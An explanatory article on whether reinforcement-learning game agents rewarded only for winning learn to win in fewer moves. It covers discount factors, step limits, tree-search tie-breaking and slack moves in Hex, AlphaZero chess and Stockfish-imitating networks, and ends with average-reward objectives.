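# Do agents rewarded only for winning learn to win in fewer moves?

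## What a win-only reward says about time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic loop. At each step the agent receives some indication of the current state of its environment and chooses an action, which changes the state, and the agent then receives a reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, so it has to work that out from the rewards. Games suit the method because the rules define the states and actions, and every finished game produces a result.

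Many designers of game-playing agents reward only the game's result. The agent gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss when the game ends, and 0 for every move before that. This win-only reward does not depend on style, margin or the number of moves. Some agents trained on it learn to win quickly anyway, while others, including very strong ones, take more moves than they need to finish a won game.

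### One game, from first move to return

Suppose the agent plays X in noughts and crosses. It takes the centre, and the opponent answers in the middle of the top row. The agent takes the top left corner, which threatens the diagonal, so the opponent blocks at the bottom right. The agent then takes the bottom left corner, which threatens both the left column and the other diagonal. The opponent can block only one, so the agent wins on its fourth move.

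The state here is the position on the board, and the action is the move. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a move in each position, and it often assigns probabilities to several moves instead of always picking the same one. If a game has seven moves and the agent makes four of them, its length, T, is seven when counting both sides' moves and four when counting only the agent's, so a figure for game length is hard to interpret unless the counting rule is clear.

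The agent's four moves brought rewards of 0, 0, 0 and +1. The return from a move is the sum of the rewards from that move onward, so it is 1 for all four moves. A learning algorithm uses returns to change the policy, making moves more probable when good returns tend to follow them.

The result of one game is noisy, so most algorithms also estimate the value of a position, which is the average return from that position if play continues with a given policy. With a win-only reward and a plain sum, the value of any position is the probability of winning from it minus the probability of losing. If the agent wins 70% of games from the empty board, draws 10% and loses 20%, the value of the empty board under that policy is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. After the double threat, the value is 1, provided the policy never misses the finishing move.

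The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step until the reward arrives. A win T moves away then counts as γ^T instead of 1. (Some texts leave the first reward undiscounted, which shifts every exponent by one but doesn't change any comparison.) At γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

### The puzzle

Under a win-only reward, that plain sum is 0 + 0 + … + 0 + result for any game, so it equals the result. T affects only the number of zeros. Two policies with the same win, draw and loss rates therefore score the same on average, even if one needs ten times as many moves. Similarly, a robot that gets +1 for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise receives a total of 1 whether it leaves after twenty steps or twenty thousand.

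Suppose an agent is to move in a won position, meaning one from which it can force a win whatever the opponent does. One move forces a win in 3 of the agent's own moves, and another forces a win in 9. The second is a slack move, one that keeps the win but makes the game longer than necessary. At γ = 1, both routes return 1. An agent that always takes the short route, one that always takes the long route and one that tosses a coin between them are therefore all playing optimally by the measure they were trained on, though their games from this position last an average of 3, 9 and 6 moves respectively.

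Real games contain such positions. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) studied a miniature chess endgame with only two kings, each trying to capture the other or reach the far side of the board. In one position on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long, one move wins in 11 ply (a ply is a single move by either side), another wins in 15 ply, and every other move loses. A win-only reward depends only on what Schmidt and colleagues call a game's result (win, draw or loss), not on its outcome, which can also include length or margin.

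Trends in game length do appear, although the arithmetic suggests there should be none. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself (self-play), with a reward only for winning and γ = 1. Its first games often ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, far longer than any competent game of backgammon, before one side won almost by accident. Evidence from AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games by self-play combined with search, points the other way. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined a strong agent of this type for the board game Hex and found that it sometimes put off a win it could have had at once.

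Average game length in self-play also moves in both directions, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) reports that the average game of an AlphaZero-style agent for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, fell from 92.4 moves to 60.8 and then rose to 71.2 over three rounds of training. The paper links its improving self-play figures to more efficient strategies. But the same agent drew all its test games, so the shorter self-play games may not reflect faster wins.

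*SPIRAL* (2025) trained a language model by self-play on simple two-player games. Over 400 training steps, the average game grew from 1.69 moves to 9.55, while the model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. One of the games was noughts and crosses, which takes at least five moves, counting both sides, to win. An average of 1.69 suggests that many early games stopped before they were properly finished, so the longer games here were probably a sign of competence.

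### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

An agent's incentive to win quickly depends on how its training set-up treats time, as well as on its reward for winning. Designers can include time in three ways or leave it out.

The most visible way to discourage long games is a penalty per move, because it appears in the reward function itself. In *DeepCrawl* (2020), a turn-based dungeon game, the agent loses 0.01 points at every step and receives, for a win, 10 points multiplied by the fraction of its health that remains. A hundred extra steps therefore reduce the reward by one point, as much as winning with a tenth of full health less.

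A discount factor below 1 changes the return without changing the reward function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that it generally encourages an agent to reach its goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Kaelbling and colleagues list three ways to interpret γ: as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, and as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Designers may have chosen γ for a reason other than speed, such as keeping the sum finite, but it still adds time pressure.

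*Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a side effect of this sort. Its agent, which also earns rewards along the way, learns to pick Charmander as its first creature because the reward for that pick arrives soonest. Charmander is the worse choice against Brock, the first major opponent, but beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps on average, well beyond the agent's effective horizon of about 333 steps (1/(1 − γ), with γ = 0.997).

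A step limit ends a game after a maximum number of steps, usually for a practical reason. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard reason for control tasks, which is to keep the agent from getting stuck for an unacceptable time in uninteresting regions. In a game, the designer also has to decide what reward to give for an unfinished game. It is usually the same as for a draw, so the agent gets no credit for a win that would have come after the cut-off.

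The remaining arrangement has no time pressure. It is rarer than one might think, because many games can go on forever between weak players and training has to stop them somehow. Hex needs no such limit. The players take turns filling cells until one of them has a chain across the board. Stones never leave the board and ties cannot occur, so a game on the 9 × 9 board ends by the 81st move. Lovering and colleagues point out that their agent's training objective had no term for game length and no discount factor.

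The position with two wins shows how differently these arrangements treat the same choice.

| Arrangement | Return for the 3-move win | Return for the 9-move win |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.01 per move, γ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| No penalty, γ = 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Step limit with 5 of the agent's moves left, γ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step limit with 100 of the agent's moves left, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No penalty, no discount, no limit | 1 | 1 |

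In a won position, a small penalty per move and a mild discount have almost the same effect. When the agent is losing, the penalty favors a quick defeat, whereas discounting favors a slow one because the −1 shrinks the longer the agent postpones it. A step limit affects the choice between a faster and a slower win only when it leaves enough moves for the faster one but not the slower.

The phrase "no explicit time penalty" therefore rules out only a per-move penalty. An agent described this way may still have trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a tight step limit, or both. One has to check all three settings before treating quick wins as a surprise, and papers often list the discount factor and step limit in a table of training parameters, far from the description of the reward.

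*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player raises an army on a grid and tries to capture the other's base. The agent came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and beat the player whom the community regards as the best of all time by 189 games to 67. In training, the winner received +1 and the loser −1, with no penalty per move and no discounting (γ = 1). The only time pressure came from a turn limit, because training stopped any game that reached 2,048 turns and gave both players 0. Self-play games averaged about 730 turns, well below the limit, but the limit may have mattered more early in training, when the policy was still poor at finding the enemy base.

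### Three things people mean by "efficient"

Calling a game-playing agent efficient can mean that it wins in few moves, that it learned from little experience, or that it needs little computing time to pick a move. Any one of these can change without changing the others.

The Generals.io agent's speed of play can be measured in turns per game. The average of 730 turns is only a rough guide, because it covers games between equal opponents and doesn't show how early a win was possible. The agent's thinking time is half a second or less per move, since the public server runs at that pace and Straka and colleagues kept up with it using a laptop processor.

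The remaining quantity is learning speed, which is separate from how many turns the trained agent needs to win. It can be measured in training time or in simulated game turns. Straka and colleagues tried training on only part of the collected experience, keeping the moves whose results differed most from the agent's value estimates. Keeping a quarter of the moves cut a training round from about 20 seconds to about 9. After 24 hours, runs that used a filter of this kind were 150 to 250 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength than runs that used everything. Per simulated game turn, however, filtered and unfiltered runs learned about equally fast. The filter therefore saved time but did not clearly improve sample efficiency, which strictly refers to how much experience an agent needs to learn.

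Thinking longer about each move doesn't necessarily lead to a faster win either, because an agent can search for a minute and still choose a slack move. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) presents chess games that AlphaZero played at roughly one minute per move, and the commentary on one clearly winning position remarks that the program "is only optimised for achieving an end result".

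A win-only reward arrives once per game, so longer games yield fewer results to learn from in the same number of simulated turns. In the Generals.io training, each processor simulated 262,144 turns per round. At 730 turns per game, that gave about 360 results, and games half as long would have given twice as many. The people paying for the training therefore have a reason to prefer short games, but this benefit isn't part of the agent's return.

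### Where speed could come from

If the undiscounted sum is the same for the 3-move and the 9-move win, a tendency towards the shorter one must come from something else. There are five main candidates.

- With γ below 1, an earlier win yields a larger return.
- With a step limit, a long route to victory may run into the cut-off and forfeit the reward.
- If every further move carries some chance of spoiling a game that the agent is winning (the hazard), a shorter route offers fewer chances for that to happen.
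- Many algorithms use bootstrapping, which means updating the value of a position from the estimated value of the next one instead of waiting for the final result, so high values may reach positions near the end of the game first and draw play towards them.
- Policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of moves that preceded good returns, may strengthen each move of a short win more than each move of a long one.

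## Slow wins under undiscounted win-only training

Without discounting, a step limit or a risk of mistakes, a win-only reward gives an agent no reason to win quickly. AlphaZero-style programs are trained under nearly these conditions, so their games show how an agent plays when fast and slow wins are worth the same.

### Every certain win is worth the same

At γ = 1, a policy that is sure to win scores 1, the maximum, so every such policy is optimal, however long it takes. This holds only if there is no step limit and the agent's later play is flawless.

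The average length of an optimal policy's games can even be infinite. Suppose that at each move an agent can either win or make a waiting move that keeps the win available. It wins with probability 1/2 on its first move, 1/3 on its second if the game is still going, 1/4 on its third, and so on. The chance that the game is still going after n of its moves is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the agent is certain to win, and its return is 1, the same as for winning at once. But the average number of moves is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

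*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contains a general version of this point in its measure of whether an agent can still reach a given state. With discounting, the measure is the expected value of γ^N under the best policy, where N is the number of steps needed. Without discounting, it is the probability that N is finite, so reaching the state in three steps counts the same as reaching it in three million.

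An agent can keep a win available at every move and still never win. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, give an example in which the agent can either stay in a state for no reward or leave and collect +1. Staying also has a value of 1, because the agent can still leave on the next step. The two actions are tied for best, but an agent that stays every time collects nothing. Lee and Ryu conclude that methods that pick the action with the highest estimated value, such as Q-learning, can fail at γ = 1 even when their estimates are very good.

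An agent can't stall forever in Hex, because the board fills up, but in chess it can stall until a draw rule ends the game.

### How tree search chooses between equal moves

An AlphaZero-style program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network assigns each legal move a prior probability and estimates the position's value between −1 and 1. The search then runs simulations. Each one follows a line of play through a growing tree of positions, evaluates the position it reaches and uses the result to update the average value of every move along the way. The program then plays the move that the search visited most often.

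The search needs a rule for deciding which move to follow next. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, give a common version, which selects the move with the highest

Q + C × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, and C is a constant that sets how strongly the priors influence the search. The second part shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search also tries other moves. If every move has the same Q, only the second part distinguishes them, so visits end up roughly proportional to the priors.

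Suppose a player has two sensible moves, an immediate win with a prior of 0.3 and a slack move with a prior of 0.7. With C = 1 and 64 simulations, if both moves have a value of 1, the winning move gets about 19 visits and the slack move about 45. If the slack move's value is 0.99, the split is about 20 to 44, and the program still plays the slack move. The winning move's value would have to be about 0.1 higher than the slack move's for it to get as many visits. In a position where nearly every move is worth more than 0.98, no move can have such a lead.

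Training doesn't necessarily correct this. The network learns to imitate the search's visit counts, so when those counts mostly reproduce the priors, the network changes little and a chance preference for a slack move can survive. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors during training to encourage exploration, but the noise doesn't favour shorter wins.

### The Hex study

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2022 Hex study by Lovering and colleagues, who examined four agents that A. L. Jones had trained for earlier research on how playing strength grows with computing power. The agents' networks had two to eight layers, and the main agent's had eight layers of 512 neurons. When rated, the agents searched 64 nodes per move. The main agent, playing first, won 92.2% of its games against MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

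Training minimised the following loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the game's result, z, with the network's value estimate, v. The second compares the search's move probabilities, π, with the network's priors, p. The third penalizes large network weights, θ. Nothing in the formula depends on the length of the game. Every position in which the eventual winner is to move has the target z = 1, whether the win comes two or thirty moves later.

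In one position that Lovering and colleagues worked out by hand, Black can complete its chain and win immediately. Another move creates a bridge, a pattern with two empty connecting cells. If the opponent fills one, Black fills the other, so the bridge guarantees a win on the next turn. The researchers ran the agent's search 100 times on this board, and in most runs the search gave the bridge a higher probability than the immediate win. The winning move led to a value of 1, but the bridge also had a high value.

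MoHex would have finished the game quickly because its programmers hard-coded it to connect the winning player's stones. The AlphaZero-style agent has no such rule and has to rely on its values and priors.

The second example comes from a self-play game. Black has three bridges, one to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge, which together guarantee a win. Any of six moves would bring the end closer, but the agent sometimes plays another move that does almost nothing. Most of the available moves have values above 0.98. The agent played on from this position 100 times and took more moves than necessary in 49 of those games. This position was chosen to illustrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how often the agent wastes moves in general.

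A broader test used dead cells and captured cells. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because that player can answer any move the opponent makes there. Lovering and colleagues generated 100 boards for each pattern, repeated the test with three random seeds and had the agent finish each game against itself. The agent passed only if it avoided the useless cells throughout. At the end of training, it still played useless moves in 25% of these tests.

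Some of the wasted moves counted in this figure may have been the loser's. In self-play the agent controls both sides, and a player who is certain to lose has no more reason to avoid a useless cell than one who is certain to win. The network also represented dead and captured cells less clearly than other patterns, so it may sometimes have failed to recognise that a cell was useless. Lovering and colleagues describe the agent as sometimes "either blind or agnostic" to a winning move.

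Another comparison in the study helps separate those two explanations. The researchers wanted to test whether the agent had learned useful patterns such as the bridge, but checking whether it used them to win wasn't enough, because it might take a slower route. They therefore added a threat, so that the opponent would win unless the agent made the right connection. By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns in these forced positions. It passed the tests less often without the threat, which the researchers attribute to longer routes to victory. Since the agent could find the connection when it had to, the results point to indifference to speed more than an inability to find the faster win, at least for these patterns.

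### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, may have shown similar behaviour in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called move 167 of its 211-move second game "slack". Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo rated the game as won and had no incentive to win by more or sooner. This example is weaker than the Hex positions because a slack move in Go often gives up points without making the game longer. It is better evidence of indifference to the margin than to speed.

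AlphaZero's chess games provide clearer examples. The 2020 study *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* trained AlphaZero without discounting on several altered versions of chess. In one version, players can capture their own pieces. About 1% of the self-captures in 10,000 games removed the player's own queen, the most powerful piece, and most of these were unnecessary and made in winning positions. Another version counts stalemate, where a player who is not in check has no legal move, as a win for the other side. AlphaZero often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate, since both were worth the same.

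In a published game from the stalemate version, White was clearly winning after move 55 and had a strong rook check available, but AlphaZero played a slower move. The published commentary on this choice includes the line "a win is a win!" Checkmate came on move 112. The commentary doesn't give the length of the fastest win from move 55, so it isn't clear how many of those 57 moves were unnecessary. At least four were, because White had a king and rook against a lone king from move 93. White can always win that ending within 16 moves, and AlphaZero took 20.

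Equal values have a similar effect in drawn positions. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a chess position in which AlphaZero, as Black, forced a draw. A human expert commented that many moves led to a draw and that AlphaZero's was the worst of them in practice, because others would have let Black win if White made a mistake, at no risk to Black. AlphaZero assigned all of the drawing moves the same value.

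### The same indecision without self-play

An agent can also win slowly without having learned from its own games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes neural networks trained to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They learned from about 15 billion of Stockfish's estimates of how likely a given move was to win. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without searching ahead during play.

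When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate. Ruoss and colleagues converted every forced mate to a win probability of 100%, which removed the difference between a fast mate and a slow one. They also sorted the probabilities into 128 equal bins, so even without a forced mate, several strong moves could share the top bin.

In one game against a human, a smaller version of the network could force mate in three moves but chose a line that led to mate in five. It had no memory of its earlier moves and no search, so nothing ensured that it would follow the same plan on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues report that their agent sometimes failed to convert a nearly certain win and could draw or lose instead. To prevent this, when the network scored all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the agent played whichever of the five Stockfish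 ranked highest.

A newer chess engine, SOLIS, has the same problem. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues trained it on 5 million positions from the same dataset (*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, 2025). SOLIS represents each position as a point in a mathematical space and chooses moves that lead towards the region of won positions. It searches a few moves ahead, but mate in 1 and mate in 20 both have a win probability of 1.0 in its training data, so it can't distinguish them.

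In one of its published games, SOLIS drew with Stockfish on move 87, with both programs searching to the same shallow depth. From move 50, Stockfish had only a king and pawns, while SOLIS had a pawn one square from becoming a queen. SOLIS never promoted the pawn, and for its last 34 moves it moved only its king and rook and captured nothing. Hamara and colleagues describe every continuation from the position as winning.

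These two systems show that indecision can arise without self-play. They are weaker evidence about what win-only reinforcement learning produces, because neither learned from the results of its own games.

### When delay costs the win

A slack move is harmless by definition, since it keeps the win, but a program can't easily tell one from a mistake. It has only an estimate of each move's value, and two moves with almost equal estimates can differ in whether they keep the win. In a game without draws, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.98 means one loss in every 100 games. The search may treat a move with that value almost like a certain win.

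The opponent's threats can also make slow moves risky. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) collected 119 xiangqi endgames in which Red can force checkmate, then checked whether Black could force mate if it were Black's turn instead. Black could do so in 106 of them, so one slow move by Red could lose the game. In the other 13 they found no such mate, so a slow move would delay Red without giving Black a win. The endgames come from classical collections of tactical puzzles, so dangerous positions are probably much more common among them than in ordinary play.

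The three-bridge position in Hex is one of the safer kind. Black can waste a move because White can attack only one bridge at a time, and Black can repair it on the next turn. But if Black ignores the attack and wastes another move, White can break the connection. Delay is therefore safe only if the agent notices when it has to respond.

Chai and colleagues also tested 12 large language models on finishing the xiangqi endgames against a strong engine. When the models could see the updated board after every move, their average success rate fell from 11.1% in positions 5 ply from mate to 1.8% in positions 11 ply from mate. The longer puzzles may be harder for other reasons, and these models are not win-only game agents. Still, the result illustrates that a theoretically certain win is worth less to a player who can't reliably carry it out.

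AlphaZero-style agents can also fail to win from winning positions. Kong and colleagues compared such agents with perfect solvers in two games. In Connect Four, the standard agent matched the solver on 78.5% of its moves. The solver scores faster wins more highly and counts a slower win as a miss, so the remaining 21.5% did not necessarily give up a win or a draw.

The other game, Chomp, avoids this ambiguity. Players take turns removing squares from a grid, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. The Chomp solver distinguishes only won positions from lost ones, so every miss from a won position gives up the win. On a 9 × 10 board, the standard agent missed on 313 of 800 moves from won positions. These errors show that self-play with search doesn't guarantee flawless play, but they don't show that delay caused the losses, because the agent may have misjudged the positions.

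The same caution applies to the Hex agent's record against MoHex. The main agent lost 7.8% of the games in which it moved first. The first player in Hex can always win with perfect play, so the agent started each game it lost there in a winning position. The win rate alone doesn't show whether it lost by delaying the win or by making an ordinary mistake earlier.

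## What a discount factor makes an agent prefer

Any discount factor below 1 makes an agent prefer a fast certain win to a slow one, when it would otherwise value them equally. This effect is easy to predict when the win is certain and the number of moves is fixed, but discounting also changes how the agent plays when it is losing and how many wins it will give up for speed.

### What a later win is worth

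Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for any other result, and let T be the number of moves the agent still needs to win. With a discount factor γ, the value of the position is E[γ^T], the average of γ^T over all the games that might follow, counting games the agent doesn't win as 0.

If the agent is certain to win in exactly T moves, the value is γ^T, which shrinks with every extra move. The shortest certain win is therefore the best one, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.9999, and γ only determines how much better it is. At γ = 0.99, each extra move reduces the value by 1%, so the absolute loss is smaller when the win is further away. Winning in 3 moves instead of 9 raises the value by 0.057, while winning in 103 instead of 109 raises it by only 0.021.

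An experiment on Atari games suggests that this pressure works in practice. *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (2022) compared several discount factors and found that heavier discounting clearly raised the final score in Freeway, where the player repeatedly crosses a busy road. According to the paper, a lightly discounted agent probably repeated the first route it found, however slow, while heavier discounting led agents to shorter ones. Freeway isn't a clean test, though, because it has a time limit and scores every crossing, so a faster route earns more even at γ = 1.

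### Discounting in two-player games

When the reward for a loss is −1, the value becomes the average of γ^T times the result. Discounting then makes the agent prefer a slower loss, because at γ = 0.99, losing in 2 moves is worth −0.980 and losing in 8 is worth −0.923.

If both players use the same γ and count the same moves, the winner's γ^T and the loser's −γ^T add up to zero, so any gain to the winner from finishing a move earlier is an equal loss to their opponent. With perfect play from a won position, the loser chooses the defence that lasts longest, and the winner takes the shortest route against it. In chess problems, "mate in three" likewise means mate in three against the best replies.

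Discounting makes a winning player try to finish sooner and a losing player try to delay the end. In self-play these effects oppose each other, so the average game may be longer or shorter than one between two players who are indifferent to game length.

A draw is worth 0 whenever it comes, and discounting shrinks the values of distant wins and losses towards 0. At γ = 0.99, a certain win 300 moves away is worth 0.049 and a certain loss at the same distance is worth −0.049. An agent in the opening of such a long game therefore has little to gain from playing for a win instead of a draw.

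### Players with different discount factors

One player's gain equals the other's loss only if both have the same discount factor. Suppose X discounts at 0.99 and O at 0.9, and they can either agree to a draw, worth 0 to both, or play a sharp line that gives X a 60% chance of winning on move 30 and O a 40% chance of winning on move 5. The sharp line is worth 0.6 × 0.740 − 0.4 × 0.951 = 0.063 to X and 0.4 × 0.590 − 0.6 × 0.042 = 0.211 to O. Both players therefore prefer it to the draw, which could never happen if they had the same discount factor. O prefers it because its lower discount factor gives very little weight to a defeat 30 moves away and much more to an early win.

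*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) provides a formal language for describing games between patient and hurried players like these. In *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) examined optimal play when players have different discount factors. In the classical version, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, both players share a discount factor, which can represent a constant chance that the game stops at each step. The game then has a single value, whichever player announces a strategy first.

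That can fail when the players have different discount factors. In one of Bahmani and colleagues' examples, the patient player has γ = 0.9 and the hurried player has γ = 0.1. The hurried player can wait at the start forever without losing anything, or move on and let the patient player choose what happens next. The patient player can then either give the hurried player 1 and return to the start, or enter a position where the hurried player loses 1 on every step forever.

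If the hurried player commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to wait, and both players get 0. The patient player can do better by committing first to a strategy that returns to the start with probability 10/19 and otherwise begins the endless payments. At γ = 0.1, the hurried player's total loss from those payments is only 10/9, because the later ones hardly count. The chance of receiving 1 exactly offsets this risk, so the hurried player loses nothing by moving on. At γ = 0.9, the same payments are worth 10 to the patient player, whose overall return rises to about 6.6.

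Bahmani and colleagues also show that the patient player may need to remember earlier moves. In another of their games, the best choice in a position depends on how the players reached it. When players share a discount factor, they need to know only the current position to make the best choice.

Their games go on forever and can give rewards at any step, so the results don't carry over directly to a board game with one reward at the end. Self-play normally avoids the problem because both sides train with the same γ. But the example of X and O shows that a win-only game can stop being a pure contest when the players' discount factors differ.

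### Why this isn't the same as a short average game

E[γ^T] depends on the distribution of game lengths as well as their average, so maximising it is different from minimising the average number of moves. At γ = 0.9, a certain win in 20 moves is worth 0.9^20 = 0.122. An even chance of winning in 10 moves or 30 is worth (0.349 + 0.042)/2 = 0.196. Both average 20 moves, but the gamble is worth 60% more, as much as a certain win in about 15.5 moves.

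γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so winning in 10 moves instead of 20 gains 0.227, while winning in 30 instead of 20 loses only 0.079. A discounted agent that expects to win therefore prefers an uncertain game length to a fixed one with the same average. An agent that expects to lose has the opposite preference, and would rather lose in exactly 20 moves than face an even chance of losing in 10 or 30.

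When the spread is modest, the certain win that is worth as much as the gamble has a length of roughly

average length − ½ × ln(1/γ) × variance,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the variance is the average squared distance from the average length. The 10-or-30 gamble has a variance of 100. At γ = 0.99, the correction is half a move, and at γ = 0.999 it is a twentieth of a move. With a mild discount and fairly predictable games, minimising the average length and maximising E[γ^T] thus come to nearly the same thing.

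Discounted value and average game length can still rank agents very differently when a few games are extremely long. The agent in the earlier example wins with probability 1/2 on its first move, 1/3 on its second if the game gets that far, 1/4 on its third and so on, so its average game length is infinite. At γ = 0.99, its value is 0.953, slightly more than the 0.951 for a certain win in five moves. Half of its games end on the first move, and once a game is very long, further moves barely reduce its discounted value.

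The uncertainty can also come from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose one plan wins in 6 moves against any defence, while a trap wins in 3 moves if the opponent falls for it and in 9 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the 6-move plan is worth 0.9415. The trap is worth 0.9135 against an opponent who always avoids it, but 0.9419 against one who falls for it half the time, slightly more than the 6-move plan.

### How many wins speed is worth

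In the 10-or-30 gamble, the agent wins either way, but at γ = 0.9 the 30-move win adds little to the gamble's value. If a draw replaces that win, the gamble is worth 0.174, still more than the 0.122 for a certain win in 20 moves. A discounted agent will therefore accept a lower chance of winning in order to win faster, and γ determines how much lower. At γ = 0.99, saving 10 moves is worth a drop in the winning chance from 100% to about 90%, if the remaining games are draws. If they are losses of the same length as the faster wins, the chance can drop only to about 95%.

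*Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) gives an example in which this trade can be a good one. In a game that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no draws, a cautious policy always wins in 100 moves. A hasty policy wins only 60% of its games, which last 10 moves on average. The cautious policy is better in a single game, where it earns 1 and the hasty policy earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Over 1,000 moves, however, the cautious policy plays 10 games and wins them all, for a total of 10. The hasty policy plays about 100 games, winning about 60 and losing about 40, for a total of about 20, or 0.02 per move against the cautious policy's 0.01.

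Whether a discounted agent makes this choice depends on γ. If both lengths are fixed, the hasty policy is worth 0.2 × γ^10 and the cautious one γ^100. The hasty policy is worth more when γ^90 is less than 0.2, which means γ is below about 0.982. At a common setting such as 0.99, the agent therefore prefers the cautious policy. The threshold moves if the lengths vary. If the hasty policy wins in 6 moves and loses in 16, its average is still 10, but the threshold rises to about 0.986 because its losses come later than its wins and so are discounted more. An agent's choice between the two policies would also narrow down its γ, and *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) studies how to infer a discount factor from behaviour.

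Trying different discount factors until the agent wins as often as possible in the available time is not guaranteed to find the best compromise. Uribe, Lozano and colleagues (2011) showed this for games with the same ±1 rewards in *Discount and speed/execution tradeoffs in Markov Decision Process games*.

Adding a third, erratic policy to the example shows how tuning can fail. It also wins 60% of its games, but half of its games last 2 moves and half last 19, regardless of the result. Its games average 10.5 moves, so it earns slightly less reward per move than a hasty policy whose games always last 10.

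| | Cautious: always wins, 100 moves | Hasty: wins 60%, 10 moves | Erratic: wins 60%, 2 or 19 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.128 |
| Value at γ = 0.98 | 0.133 | 0.163 | 0.164 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Value at γ = 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward per move | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

The hasty policy earns the most per move, but it doesn't have the highest value at any γ. The erratic policy has a higher value when γ is below about 0.986, because discounting favors uncertain lengths, and the cautious policy has a higher value when γ is above about 0.982.

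### Reward per move as the objective

The alternative is to maximize reward per move directly. Researchers call this objective average reward and define it as the long-run total reward divided by the number of moves. For an agent that plays the same game repeatedly, it equals the average reward per game divided by the average number of moves per game. Only the average length matters, so if a win earns a reward of 1, an agent that always wins in 20 moves earns 0.05 per move, the same as one that wins half its games in 10 moves and the other half in 30.

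Uribe Muriel and colleagues restate a known result that relates this ratio to a fixed penalty per move. Let ρ be the highest reward per move that any policy can achieve. The policy that achieves it is also the best policy in an undiscounted game that subtracts ρ for every move, and its net score in that game is 0. If another policy scored above 0, its reward would exceed ρ times its number of moves, so it would get more than ρ per move, which contradicts the definition of ρ.

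In the example with the cautious and hasty policies, ρ is 0.02 per move. The hasty policy loses 0.2 over its 10 moves, for a net score of 0. The cautious policy loses 2 over its 100 moves, for a net score of −1. With a penalty of 0.001 per move, the hasty policy would score 0.19 and the cautious policy 0.9, so the cautious policy would be better. The hasty policy is better only when the penalty exceeds about 0.009 per move.

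Nobody knows ρ in advance, so Uribe Muriel and colleagues propose a method that sets a trial charge, trains an agent against it with any ordinary learning algorithm, and then adjusts the charge. The method repeats these steps until the best policy's net score is 0. On a queueing problem, a standard test for average-reward methods, it performed about as well as the best competing set-up and had one fewer setting to tune.

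Another way to reach the same objective is to let the discounted return continue from one game into the next. In the examples so far, the return stops when the game ends, so a fast policy gets no credit for the extra games it has time to play. Over an endless series of games at γ = 0.99, the cautious policy is worth 0.58 and the hasty one 1.89. The hasty policy stays ahead as γ approaches 1, whereas with separate games the cautious one overtakes it. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) reviews a general result consistent with this. In a finite problem, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, and that policy also has the highest average reward.

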